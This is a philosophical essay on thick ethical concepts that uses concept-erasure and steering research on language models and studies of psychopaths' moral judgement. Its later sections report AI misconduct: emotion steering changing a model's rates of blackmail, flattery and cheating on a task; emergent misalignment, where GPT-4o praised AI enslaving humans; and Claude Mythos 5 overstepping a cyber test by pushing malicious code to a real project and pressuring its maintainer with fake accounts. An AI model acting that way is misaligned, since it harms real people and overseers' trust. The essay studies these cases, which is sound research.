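A follower of Hare could make a better argument from the model's success. A trained model is a very long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them, so someone with enough time could carry out the arithmetic without using any evaluative concept. If the results matched the villagers' verdicts on new acts, the arithmetic would be a finite, non-evaluative procedure for sorting acts as the villagers do. According to the pattern argument, there must be something of this kind to learn.

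Defenders of shapelessness can reply that the model sorts descriptions rather than acts, and that whoever wrote a description may already have used the concept to choose the details. They can add that the numbers came from the writing of people who use evaluative words, so the procedure depends on those people's mastery of the words.

Neither reply supports the claim that nobody could predict the villagers by a procedure stated in non-evaluative terms, since the arithmetic would be such a procedure. A defender would have to add that carrying out the arithmetic isn't enough to understand the word. That is plausible, but it concerns understanding rather than prediction.

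### A sharper test with "thrifty" and "stingy"

Moral foundations are too broad to show how a thick concept combines description and evaluation. The care direction may not separate cruelty from kindness, since both concern care. In one Qwen model, the features close to this direction included one for bullying and one for compassion.

Pairs like "thrifty" and "stingy" would be more revealing. Both words describe someone who spends little, but "thrifty" is praise and "stingy" is criticism. Researchers could write scenes that use neither word and ask people to classify them. In one scene, a widow wears the same coat for ten winters and uses the money she saves to pay for her grandson's school trip. In another, a man with plenty of money saves the same amount by leaving his mother's room unheated.

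The researchers could then use other pairs, such as "nosy" and "curious" or "arrogant" and "confident", to find a general direction from criticism to praise. The model would be representing the words roughly as Separability suggests if that direction also separated the widow from the man, and if steering along it changed "stingy" to "thrifty" without changing the model's estimate of how much he had spent. If every pair needed its own direction, that would fit Inseparability better.

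A second measurement would test whether the model could sort new scenes using only the information about spending. On Hare's view, it should succeed once it has the full descriptive meaning of "stingy". Elstein and Hurka would expect it to fail, because the widow and the man saved the same amount and only a view about what is worth paying for distinguishes them. McDowell would also expect it to fail, so failure could count against Hare but would not decide between McDowell's view and that of Elstein and Hurka.

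Researchers could get closer to the outsider's position by inventing a community with a concept that appears in no training text. One copy of the model would be given 50 of the community's verdicts, and another would be given the same verdicts plus an explanation of what the community's members object to. If both copies predicted new verdicts equally well, the examples alone would have been enough. Even then, the model could be relying on human concepts it had already learned, as Kirchin's anthropologist used the concept of taboo to understand "schmaboo".

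## What a model loses when evaluative information is removed

Researchers can test whether a model's predictions depend on the evaluative information it contains by removing that information and seeing what the model then gets wrong. The results of this method, called concept erasure, are easy to misread, even in a very simple case.

### A concept built from two coin tosses

Suppose an act is cruel only if it causes suffering and is unjustified. The first condition is descriptive and the second is evaluative. Suppose also that each condition holds for half of all acts, and that the two are independent. Then there are four equally common kinds of act.

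| Example | Causes suffering | Unjustified | Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog for fun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting a broken leg | Yes | No | No |
| Reading a stranger's diary undetected | No | Yes | No |
| Making tea | No | No | No |

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin. Since a quarter of acts are cruel, the uncertainty about whether a random act is cruel is

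−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.811 bits

Without the evaluation, a reasoner knows only whether an act causes suffering. Half of the acts cause none, and the reasoner can be sure that these aren't cruel. The other half are as likely to be cruel as not, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about each. The average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the description alone removes 0.311 of the original 0.811 bits.

From the description alone, the reasoner knows which half of the acts includes all the cruel ones, but its accuracy doesn't reflect this. Its best guesses will be right about every harmless act and half of the harmful ones, or 75 per cent of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the acts and always answered "not cruel" would do equally well. But if asked for the probability that an act is cruel, the reasoner could say 0 per cent for making tea and 50 per cent for kicking the dog, while the person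 who knew nothing would have to say 25 per cent for both.

This example assumes that the description leaves open whether an act is justified. Suppose instead that an act is unjustified exactly when it does nobody any good. A reasoner who knows whether anyone benefited can then work out the evaluation, so complete erasure has to delete that fact too. If the reasoner does badly afterwards, we can't tell whether it needed the evaluation or only the fact about whether anyone benefited. Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ in value without differing in some other way. If they are right, a full enough description would always create this problem.

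### Linear erasure and what survives it

*LEACE* (2023) describes a method of linear erasure, which stops any linear classifier from detecting a concept in a model's internal activity. It relies on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activity is the same for every class. The method rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear adjustments that make the averages equal, this one changes the activity least.

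The four acts show what can survive when cruelty is erased from a model. Suppose the model represents each act by two numbers, the first for suffering and the second for being unjustified. The cruel act is at (1, 1) and the other three average (⅓, ⅓), so the method removes the direction between these two points.

| Act | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog for fun | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
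| Setting a broken leg | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Reading a stranger's diary undetected | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Making tea | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The three harmless or justified acts now average (0.5, 0.5), the same point as the cruel act, so a linear classifier learns nothing. But a non-linear classifier can check whether an act lies in the middle. Half the acts there are cruel and none of the others are, which again gives 0.311 bits. Language models are also non-linear, so they might use a trace like this.

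The erasure has also made kicking a dog indistinguishable from making tea. Suffering correlates with cruelty, so removing information about cruelty also removed some information about suffering.

A later layer of a model may rebuild what an earlier one has lost, so *LEACE* includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at the first layer, passes the altered activity to the next layer and repeats the process to the end. Scrubbing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters raised its error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one character. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so general damage doesn't explain the increase. The size of the loss depends on the erasure method as well as the concept. A cruder method raised the error in the same model to 3.24,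 apparently because it destroyed more useful information along with part of speech.

Some concepts can be erased from a model with little loss of accuracy. When *LEACE* removed gender from the representations of short biographies in an older model called BERT, linear classifiers could no longer recover it, but accuracy in predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. If predicting what people do depends as little on evaluative information as predicting their professions depended on gender, erasing that information should reduce accuracy about as little.

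### What complete erasure must cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that when no classifier of any kind can recover a concept *A* after erasure, at most H(*X* | *A*) bits of information about the original representation *X* can remain. This quantity is the uncertainty about *X* that remains when only *A* is known. The proof assumes a finite number of representations, each belonging to only one class, so that the representation determines the concept.

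For the four acts, the full representation contains 2 bits and cruelty accounts for 0.811 of them, so at most 1.189 bits can remain once information about cruelty is removed. Recording every cruel act, at random, as one of the other three kinds reaches this limit. Someone who kicked a dog might then be recorded as having made tea. Nobody could tell from the records which acts had been cruel, but a quarter of the records would be false.

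The limit applies to the total amount of information and doesn't determine which predictions will suffer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that bears on this question. Suppose we want to predict whether drivers will stop confiding in a manager, and they stop more often after the manager has been cruel. If we linearly erase cruelty from the model's activity across all cases, then either the activity no longer contains any linear information about whether the drivers will stop confiding, or a linear classifier can still detect cruelty among cases with the same outcome.

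In one hospital's collection of chest X-rays, 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one. After researchers linearly erased information about tubes, classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

This result makes a poor score after erasure harder to interpret. A model might have predicted the drivers' silence from something that tends to accompany cruelty, such as raised voices, and erasing cruelty could remove that information too. The proof also means that testing a probe on all the cases together isn't a sufficient check. He and colleagues give the example of a number that records only whether two coins landed differently. By itself, the number gives no information about the first coin, but anyone who also sees the second coin can use the number to work out how the first landed.

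### Disabling emotion concepts

In an early study, *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, got worse at recognising emotions when they disabled parts of it that represented emotion concepts. The task was to judge whether Reddit comments expressed each of 27 emotions, and the model's accuracy ranged from 68 per cent for realisation to 96 per cent for gratitude. Separately, people rated the emotions on 14 attributes, including how pleasant each one feels and how fair the events that cause it are.

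For each attribute, Li and colleagues ranked the model's 36,864 artificial neurons by how closely differences in their activity between emotions matched differences in people's ratings. They then set the outputs of the top 1,500 to 6,000 neurons to zero and repeated the questions. For comparison, they also disabled equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons.

For 12 of the 14 attributes, including pleasantness and fairness, disabling the selected neurons reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones. The difference was greatest when 4,000 neurons were disabled, about a tenth of the total. The attributes the model relied on most also tended to be those that best explained which emotions people think are similar, with an average correlation of 0.47.

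This is some evidence that the model relied on evaluative information. But accuracy also fell when Li and colleagues disabled the neurons for how arousing an emotion is and how expected its causes are, so the effect wasn't specific to evaluation. They didn't test the model on unrelated tasks, so the selected neurons may have been important for reading sentences of any kind. The rest of the network may also still contain the information after those neurons are set to zero. Recognising remorse in a comment is a much narrower skill than predicting what a remorseful person will do.

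### Side effects on other qualities

Changing how positively or negatively a model represents something usually changes other things as well. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) studied the lists of numbers that models start with for each word in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They used pairs of opposites to find directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. The positions of 301 words on these scales had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

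The researchers then moved words along one scale and asked the models about another. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made a model more likely to associate winter with kindness. This side effect was larger when the two scales were more closely aligned, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) found the same pattern in the middle layers of two Llama models, using 32 scales. The side effects were much weaker in the model with 70 billion parameters than in the one with 3 billion. But steering also had about a tenth of the effect on the target scale in the larger model, so its side effects may have been weaker because it was harder to steer, not because it kept the qualities further apart.

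In both studies, the biggest difference between words was roughly how good or bad they were, so erasing that difference would disturb many scales at once. Transforming the activity first could make the scales overlap less, but when Kozlowski and colleagues tried a transformation of this kind, the models' average match with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They concluded that the overlap reflects what the words mean to people and isn't just a result of fitting many features into limited space.

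This result offers only weak support for Inseparability. "Kind" also overlaps with "soft", yet we can understand that a cushion is soft without thinking of kindness. The overlap shows that people associate the two qualities, which can still be distinct. But the overlap does create a practical problem for erasure. Evaluation may seem unusually important to a model only because it overlaps with so many other features, so any control feature should overlap with others to a similar extent.

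### Good, true or just "yes"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a single direction in a model's activity that seemed to represent both "good" and "true". They asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", then found the direction along which its activity varied most just before it answered. This direction accounted for 26.3 per cent of the variation and correlated with the model's answers at 0.89.

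Steering along the direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. In another test, the model judged statements about alphabetical order, and the statements' positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a separate truth direction. The two directions need not be nearly parallel to produce this correlation, because the statements fell into two groups, true and false, and different directions can separate the same groups.

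Steering against the correct answer damaged the model's reasoning. In one case, it concluded that "ice" comes before "house" and explained that I comes before H in the alphabet. It also gave false reasons when answering factual questions. In all eight models Lu and colleagues tested, stronger steering against the truth made consistent but false explanations more common.

Some results suggest that the direction they called the valence-assent axis is more than a yes/no axis, although "support", "positive" and "right" are all ways of answering yes. The effects appeared whether the model answered with words, arbitrary letters or numbers from 0 to 9. Steering also changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" when there was no statement to agree with, but had no significant effect on its choice between words such as "apple" and "banana".

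Other evidence suggests that the axis has more to do with endorsing a claim than with recognising good things. In smaller models, it matched the models' own answers better than it matched the truth. Lu and colleagues expect it to have little influence on a sum such as 3 + 8, which requires no stance. The axis probably carries a general tendency towards endorsement or approval that isn't tied to the word "yes".

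Questions about bad conduct would help show whether the axis represents assent or how good Carol's conduct was. A "yes" to "Was Carol cruel?" should lie at the same end as a "yes" to "Was Carol kind?" in the first case, and at the opposite end in the second.

Lu and colleagues steered the model along this axis but didn't erase it, so their results don't show what the model would be unable to do without it. If someone erased the axis and the model then failed to predict how the drivers would react to Carol, it might only have lost the ability to commit to an answer. Asking it a question about alphabetical order would test this, because a model that couldn't commit to an answer would fail that question too.

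### Recognising toxicity without producing it

To avoid swearing on air, a radio presenter has to know which words are swear words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar with language models in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on the same amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each version's training text.

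The versions trained on more 4chan posts were better at recognising toxic text. Without steering, they also tended to produce more of it, but steering them away from toxicity worked much better than it did for versions trained on fewer 4chan posts, as the results for the clean version and the version with 10 per cent 4chan posts show. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher error means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

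| | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, clean | Error, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan posts was less than half as toxic as the model trained without them, and the two lost almost the same amount of general ability. Strong steering reduced general ability more. Once 4chan posts exceeded 10 per cent of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic, though still less toxic than the steered model trained without them.

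The proposed explanation is that a model with few examples of a concept represents it using directions that it also uses for unrelated concepts. In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature overlapped less with the others when the training data included more examples of it. This explanation is less certain for the larger model's results, because 4chan posts differ from clean web text in many ways besides toxicity.

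Filtering out toxic text removes some of a model's information about toxicity, while steering reduces toxicity's influence on what the model writes. A model can't act on information it doesn't have, so completely erasing information about an evaluation also removes its influence, but removing the influence may leave the information in place.

Erasing evaluative information from a model tests whether a task requires tracking an evaluation. Removing that information's influence on the model's choices comes closer to testing whether the task requires sharing the evaluation. Suppose researchers steered a model so that it no longer avoided cruel options, and it predicted people as well as before. That would suggest that good prediction doesn't require the model to act on a dislike of cruelty. But the model might still be using information about cruelty, so the result wouldn't show that it could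 predict people without it.

### The experiment still needed

A better test of whether predicting people requires tracking their evaluations would separately erase information about those evaluations and comparable features unrelated to evaluation. It should compare how much each erasure worsens the model's predictions about people and its performance on unrelated tasks.

The first difficulty is erasing an evaluation without deleting the description of the act. Researchers could invent two villages that object to different things. The same comic speech at a wedding might scandalise one village and delight the other, so the description of the speech wouldn't determine the evaluation. The model could still work out the evaluation if it knew which village had heard the speech and what that village objects to. Complete erasure would therefore have to remove the model's information about each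 village's values, which is what the experiment is meant to do.

The researchers would erase evaluative information at every layer, then check for traces with both linear and non-linear classifiers, including among stories with the same outcome.

Removing random directions would be a useful control, but it wouldn't be enough. Researchers should also remove features that match the evaluation in how easily they can be decoded, how much of the model's activity they account for, how much they overlap with other features and how strongly they are associated with what people do in the stories. For example, villagers might avoid each other as often on market days as after an act they disapprove of, even though the market doesn't cause the avoidance. Removing information about market days would then show how much a model loses when the removed information is only correlated with the outcome.

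In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of language models that respond to what people believe and intend. They compared stories that require reasoning about beliefs and intentions with similar stories that don't. One set concerned moral responsibility, but they were looking for representations of mental states, not evaluations. Matching stories in the same way could help researchers find evaluative features and choose controls for them.

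The predictions about people should include what the villagers will call an act and whether they will avoid the person who did it. They should also include some that probably don't depend on evaluation, such as which path people will take when the lane floods. The unrelated tasks could include grammar, arithmetic and alphabetical order, with some yes/no questions among them. These invented results show how to make the comparison:

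| Accuracy | Nothing erased | Control feature erased | Evaluation erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting people | 80% | 78% | 66% |
| Unrelated tasks | 80% | 78% | 77% |

Erasing the evaluation lowers the model's accuracy at predicting people by 12 points more than erasing the control does, but lowers its accuracy on unrelated tasks by only 1 point more. The 11-point difference is an estimate of how much the model relies on evaluative information specifically for predicting people. Researchers should also score the model's probabilities, because accuracy can fail to show information the model still has, as it did with the coin tosses.

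Even a large difference would show only that this model relies on the information, since another reasoner might manage without it. The researchers could therefore continue training the model with the erasure in place. If it recovered and non-linear classifiers still found no trace of the villagers' values, it would have found another way to predict the villagers, which would support Replacement. But it might instead recover by storing their values in a form that the erasure misses, a possibility that *LEACE* raises for any model trained under such a constraint. That kind of recovery would suggest that tracking their values is hard to do without.

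A further version could test whether thin concepts are enough. The researchers would erase only the model's information about what kind of fault the villagers see in each act, and keep its information about how good or bad they think the act is. If the model could still predict whether the villagers would laugh at the offender, refuse to lend him money or keep their children away from him, it could make these predictions without thick concepts. If it could predict only that they would disapprove, it would need information about whether they thought him vain, dishonest or cruel.

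## Whether competent use requires caring

To test whether using a thick concept well requires sharing its evaluation, researchers need someone who can track the evaluation but doesn't care, like Tom, who saw that helping Owen would be kind but didn't help. The usual human candidates are psychopaths, whom psychologists describe as charming, dishonest and impulsive, with little empathy or guilt. If psychopaths can tell which acts are cruel as well as anyone else can, then using the concept competently doesn't require minding cruelty.

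### Telling moral rules from conventions

The best-known early evidence suggesting that psychopaths lack some moral understanding came from a task that psychologists first used with children. A child hears that a pupil talked in class or pulled someone's hair, and says whether it would have been all right if the teacher had allowed it. According to the philosopher Neil Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* (2013), children as young as three say that a teacher can permit talking but not hair-pulling. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hair-pulling moral.

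In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates. The psychopaths distinguished much less between moral and conventional rules, which Blair explained by their lack of empathy. Someone who isn't bothered by other people's pain may see the rule against hurting them as no different from a rule about parking.

But the psychopaths tended to say that breaking any rule would be wrong, even with permission. If they thought all rules were conventions, they should have said that permission would make hitting people acceptable. Blair suggested that they hoped for early release and wanted to show how seriously they now took rules. If he was right, we can learn little from their answers about whether they could tell moral rules from conventions.

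In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. This removed the incentive to condemn everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they identified that half.

Levy objects that Aharoni and colleagues changed the task. Blair had asked inmates what they thought was wrong, while Aharoni and colleagues asked what most people would think. An anthropologist could do well on the second question without believing any of the answers, and Levy denies that this would amount to moral knowledge. He also points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the prisoners' performance, and that prisoners with more marked emotional symptoms of psychopathy did somewhat worse.

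Levy's objection makes the experiment more useful for this question. Predicting what most people will condemn is one way to track their evaluations, and the prisoners' overall level of psychopathy didn't seem to prevent them from doing it. The instructions did make the task easier, though, because a prisoner who was sure about six of the moral wrongs on the list of 16 acts would only have had to find two more.

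### Judging dilemmas

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In one, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, someone can save the five by diverting the train onto a track where it will kill one. Most people are more willing to divert the train than to push the man.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care* (2010), gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups were less willing to cause harm when they had to do it with their own hands, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they accepted the harm. The psychopaths did differ emotionally. In a separate test, a stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in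 the psychopaths.

The title of Cima and colleagues' paper claims more than their experiment can support. With only 14 psychopaths, each man's answer moved the group's result by seven percentage points. In four of the eleven dilemmas where a hands-on harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths' rate of accepting the harm was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than the other groups', and the study was too small to show whether this was chance. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about conduct rather than right and wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separated the two questions and found a difference only in what people would choose.

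A larger body of evidence comes from *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), which combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, that used either dilemmas or tests of moral reasoning. In the reasoning tests, people typically rank the considerations relevant to a problem, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation averaged 0.18 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that even 0.14 may be too high.

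A separate analysis of nine samples covered a questionnaire on how much weight people give to different moral concerns.

| | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Accepting the harm in dilemmas | 0.16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Weight given to harm | −0.26 |
| Weight given to fairness | −0.17 |
| Weight given to purity | −0.15 |
| Weight given to authority | −0.14 |
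| Weight given to loyalty | −0.07 (not significant) |

People with more psychopathic traits said that harm mattered less to them, although this correlation wasn't significantly larger than the others. The questionnaire comes closer to measuring which evaluations people share than which they can track. The dilemmas are hard to interpret either way, because many moral philosophers defend accepting one death to prevent five, and a person who agrees with them hasn't shown ignorance of right and wrong.

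### Whether these tests require thick concepts

Someone could do well on most of these tests with only the concepts of permissible and wrong. The children's task adds a question about whether an authority could change the verdict, but answering it doesn't require distinguishing cruelty from unfairness or negligence. A prisoner who knows that hitting a waiter is wrong, and that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant merely breaks a convention, may still be unable to see what was cruel about asking Owen to read.

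Two other studies come closer to testing thick concepts, and both found differences. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic offenders and 25 others to judge stories that varied in what a person intended and what happened. The groups differed only over accidents, which the psychopaths thought more permissible. Judging an accident, like judging negligence, often involves deciding whether the person should have been more careful.

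*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* studies something closer to cruelty. It found that people in the community with more psychopathic traits made unusual judgements about frightening others, but nearly normal ones about physical harm. It suggests this is because people can learn general principles about injury without feeling anything, while judging how bad it is to frighten someone depends more on responding to their distress. Much cruelty, including Carol's, causes distress without injury.

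These differences could still mean only that psychopaths have different standards. A man who says it is acceptable to frighten a colleague may know that everyone else would call it cruel. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tested this by asking some American online workers which actions they personally found acceptable, and others which actions society would find acceptable. If psychopathic traits affected only people's own standards, they should not have affected the answers about society. The results suggested that the differences come partly from people's own standards and partly from their understanding of society's standards.

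A test of thick concepts could use several versions of the morning at the depot. In one, Carol has forgotten that Owen can barely read. In another, the drivers take turns to read the rules and it is Owen's turn. In a third, Carol always picks the driver she likes least. Participants would say whether most people would call her cruel, careless, unfair or none of these, and would receive money for each correct answer. If psychopaths did as well as other people, that would be good evidence that they can use these concepts without caring. If they did well only when paid, the problem would be inattention rather than a lack of understanding.

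### Whether psychopaths really don't care

All this evidence bears on caring only if psychopaths care less than other people. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes an experiment on prisoners' automatic reactions. When most people see a word like "murder", they become more likely to respond negatively to whatever comes next, in less than a second and without choosing to. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed this effect, but those high in psychopathy showed little or none of it after words for moral wrongs, although they still showed it after other unpleasant things.

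Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that they in effect use moral words in inverted commas. That would make them like the boy who called it "rude" to wear a cap at his grandmother's table. But the experiment measured a reaction to words, so while it supports the claim that psychopaths don't share the usual evaluation of murder, it doesn't show how well they can work out which acts other people will condemn.

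The evidence about empathy is less clear. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* discusses a review of 66 studies, published between 1980 and 2023, that used the standard clinical checklist for psychopathy. The reviewers found little evidence that people who score highly on it lack empathy. They did not calculate an average effect because so many of the studies had left out results. If psychopaths care about other people more than their reputation suggests, their good performance on moral tests is weaker evidence that someone could do well without caring.

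Many people who treat others badly may be worse at understanding other people's feelings, not simply less moved by them. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Antisocial groups, who need not be psychopaths, scored 0.43 standard deviations below others at understanding what people feel, but only 0.11 below them at sharing those feelings.

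Whether we can call psychopaths cruel may also depend on how much they understand. Dana Nelkin has argued that only someone who can recognise and respond to moral considerations can be cruel. Talbert (2021) replies that even if psychopaths can't be "cruel" in that sense, what they do can still deserve blame. Anyone using "cruel" as Nelkin does would first have to settle how well the offender understood the wrong.

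### Emotion concepts and a model's preferences

Researchers can change a language model's motivation more directly than a prisoner's. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by its authors' employer, Anthropic. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then used its internal activity as it processed the stories to find a direction in that activity for each emotion. Activity along these directions depended on the meaning of a text and not only on its emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the activity varied with the size of the dose.

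The researchers then had the model choose between pairs of activities, drawn from a set of 64, and used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

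Steering showed that these directions could influence the model's choices. Adding "blissful" activity while the model processed the description of an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" activity lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, an activity previously tied with another would be chosen over it about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second. Emotion directions also affected how often the model used blackmail, flattered users or cheated to get a high score on a task.

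Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in a model that represent emotions but don't belong to any one character. The same direction can respond to a frightened user and influence what the model does next. So representing an emotion and being influenced by it are not completely separate in this model, whereas they would be in Bensinger's genie.

Still, the steering experiment doesn't show that the model shares any particular evaluation. Adding "hostile" activity to the words "format data into tables" may lead the model to represent the task as hostile. It could then reject the task for that reason, with no change in its preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

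### A good or bad state that leaves no words behind

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to separate what a model has read from the state it was in while reading. As a model processes a text, it stores some of its calculations about each word and reuses them later. Two copies of a model can therefore be given the same text but have different stored calculations.

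In the main version of the experiment, a model wrote short passages about its experience in two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser then had it process the text again while they steered it towards a positive or negative state during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked it which zone it would like to continue in. Although the text was the same whichever way they had steered, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. Stronger steering had a larger effect, and steering in random directions had much less effect. The result was robust in five of the seven models they tested.

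For one model, Berg and Kaiser could compare versions from successive stages of training. The effect was almost absent in the base model and still small after the model had learned to imitate good answers. It appeared mainly in the next stage, when the developers trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or other judges preferred. The base model evidently distinguished good states from bad ones, since Berg and Kaiser found the direction in its activity, but this had little influence on its choices. The model had gained this information by learning to predict text, and later training seems to have turned it into something like a motive. A more mundane possibility is that base models are bad at following instructions to choose, just as they were bad at rating how intentional the chairman's side effects were.

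This comes closer to sharing an evaluation than anything in the studies of moral foundations, because the evaluation affects what the model picks. But the evaluation may not be the model's own in any strong sense. The effect was about the same size when the passages described somebody else's visit. The steering also changed the model's predictions about which zone a third person would choose, even though that person had visited neither zone. The model seems to have stored something like "this is a good place", which could inform a prediction about anyone.

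Berg and Kaiser also let one model control its own steering. The model didn't give itself positive states more often than when the steering was off, but it regularly removed negative ones, and did so more often when they were stronger. None of these experiments involved cruelty or any other thick concept.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Training can also make a model's conduct much worse, so researchers can test whether its moral knowledge gets worse too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time. It sometimes said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the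 users in the examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

The comparison suggests that the model responded to the betrayal of the user as well as to the code. Described neutrally, flawed code and praise for enslaving humans have almost nothing in common. An obvious explanation for why the model went from one to the other is that it already represented both as things a malicious assistant would produce. If so, its harmful behavior depended on its knowledge of what people condemn.

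Betley and colleagues didn't test whether the altered model could still tell cruel acts from kind ones, but indirect evidence suggests it could. Most of its answers to the same questions remained ordinary, and researchers at OpenAI later found that training such a model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it morality from scratch. A direct test would ask the model to classify difficult new cases of cruelty and negligence before and after the harmful training. McDowell's followers should expect it to get worse at this as its conduct gets worse, while Bensinger should expect no change.

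### A model that attacked real people

An unplanned incident in July 2026 provided evidence on this question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test environment was connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 attempts, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

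In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. During the attacks, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

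Mythos 5's answers to direct questions are hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that nobody was real. If it had believed that, its mistake would have been about the facts, like that of a soldier who fires a gun he thinks is empty. So a false belief of this kind is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Two readings

On one reading, these cases show that it is possible to know something without being sufficiently motivated to act on it. The prisoners knew what other people would condemn, and Mythos 5 knew that its attack would harm someone, but the knowledge didn't move them enough. The orthogonality thesis would predict this, and this reading is the simplest explanation of why the answers were so often right.

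Anyone who accepts this reading has to explain why prisoners with marked emotional symptoms did worse at sorting moral wrongs. One explanation is that people learn less about what doesn't interest them. Someone bored by wine will probably confuse Burgundy with Bordeaux, even if his palate is fine. If the same is true of psychopaths, practice and payment should remove most of the difference.

The model's excuses are harder to explain. A model that didn't care at all about harming people would have had no need to persuade itself that the people weren't real. Perhaps training had taught it to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, whatever it went on to do. Or perhaps it did treat avoiding harm as a reason, but a weaker one than finishing the task. It would then be more like a person who gives in to temptation than a psychopath, and would not be an example of a reasoner that knows without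 caring.

On the other reading, the knowledge was shallower than it seemed. The prisoners may have learned which acts people call wrong without grasping why, and Mythos 5 may have learned what to say when somebody asks about harm. This reading fits the unusual judgements about fear and accidents, where a memorised list of wrongs is less useful. It also fits McDowell's argument that virtue is a kind of knowledge.

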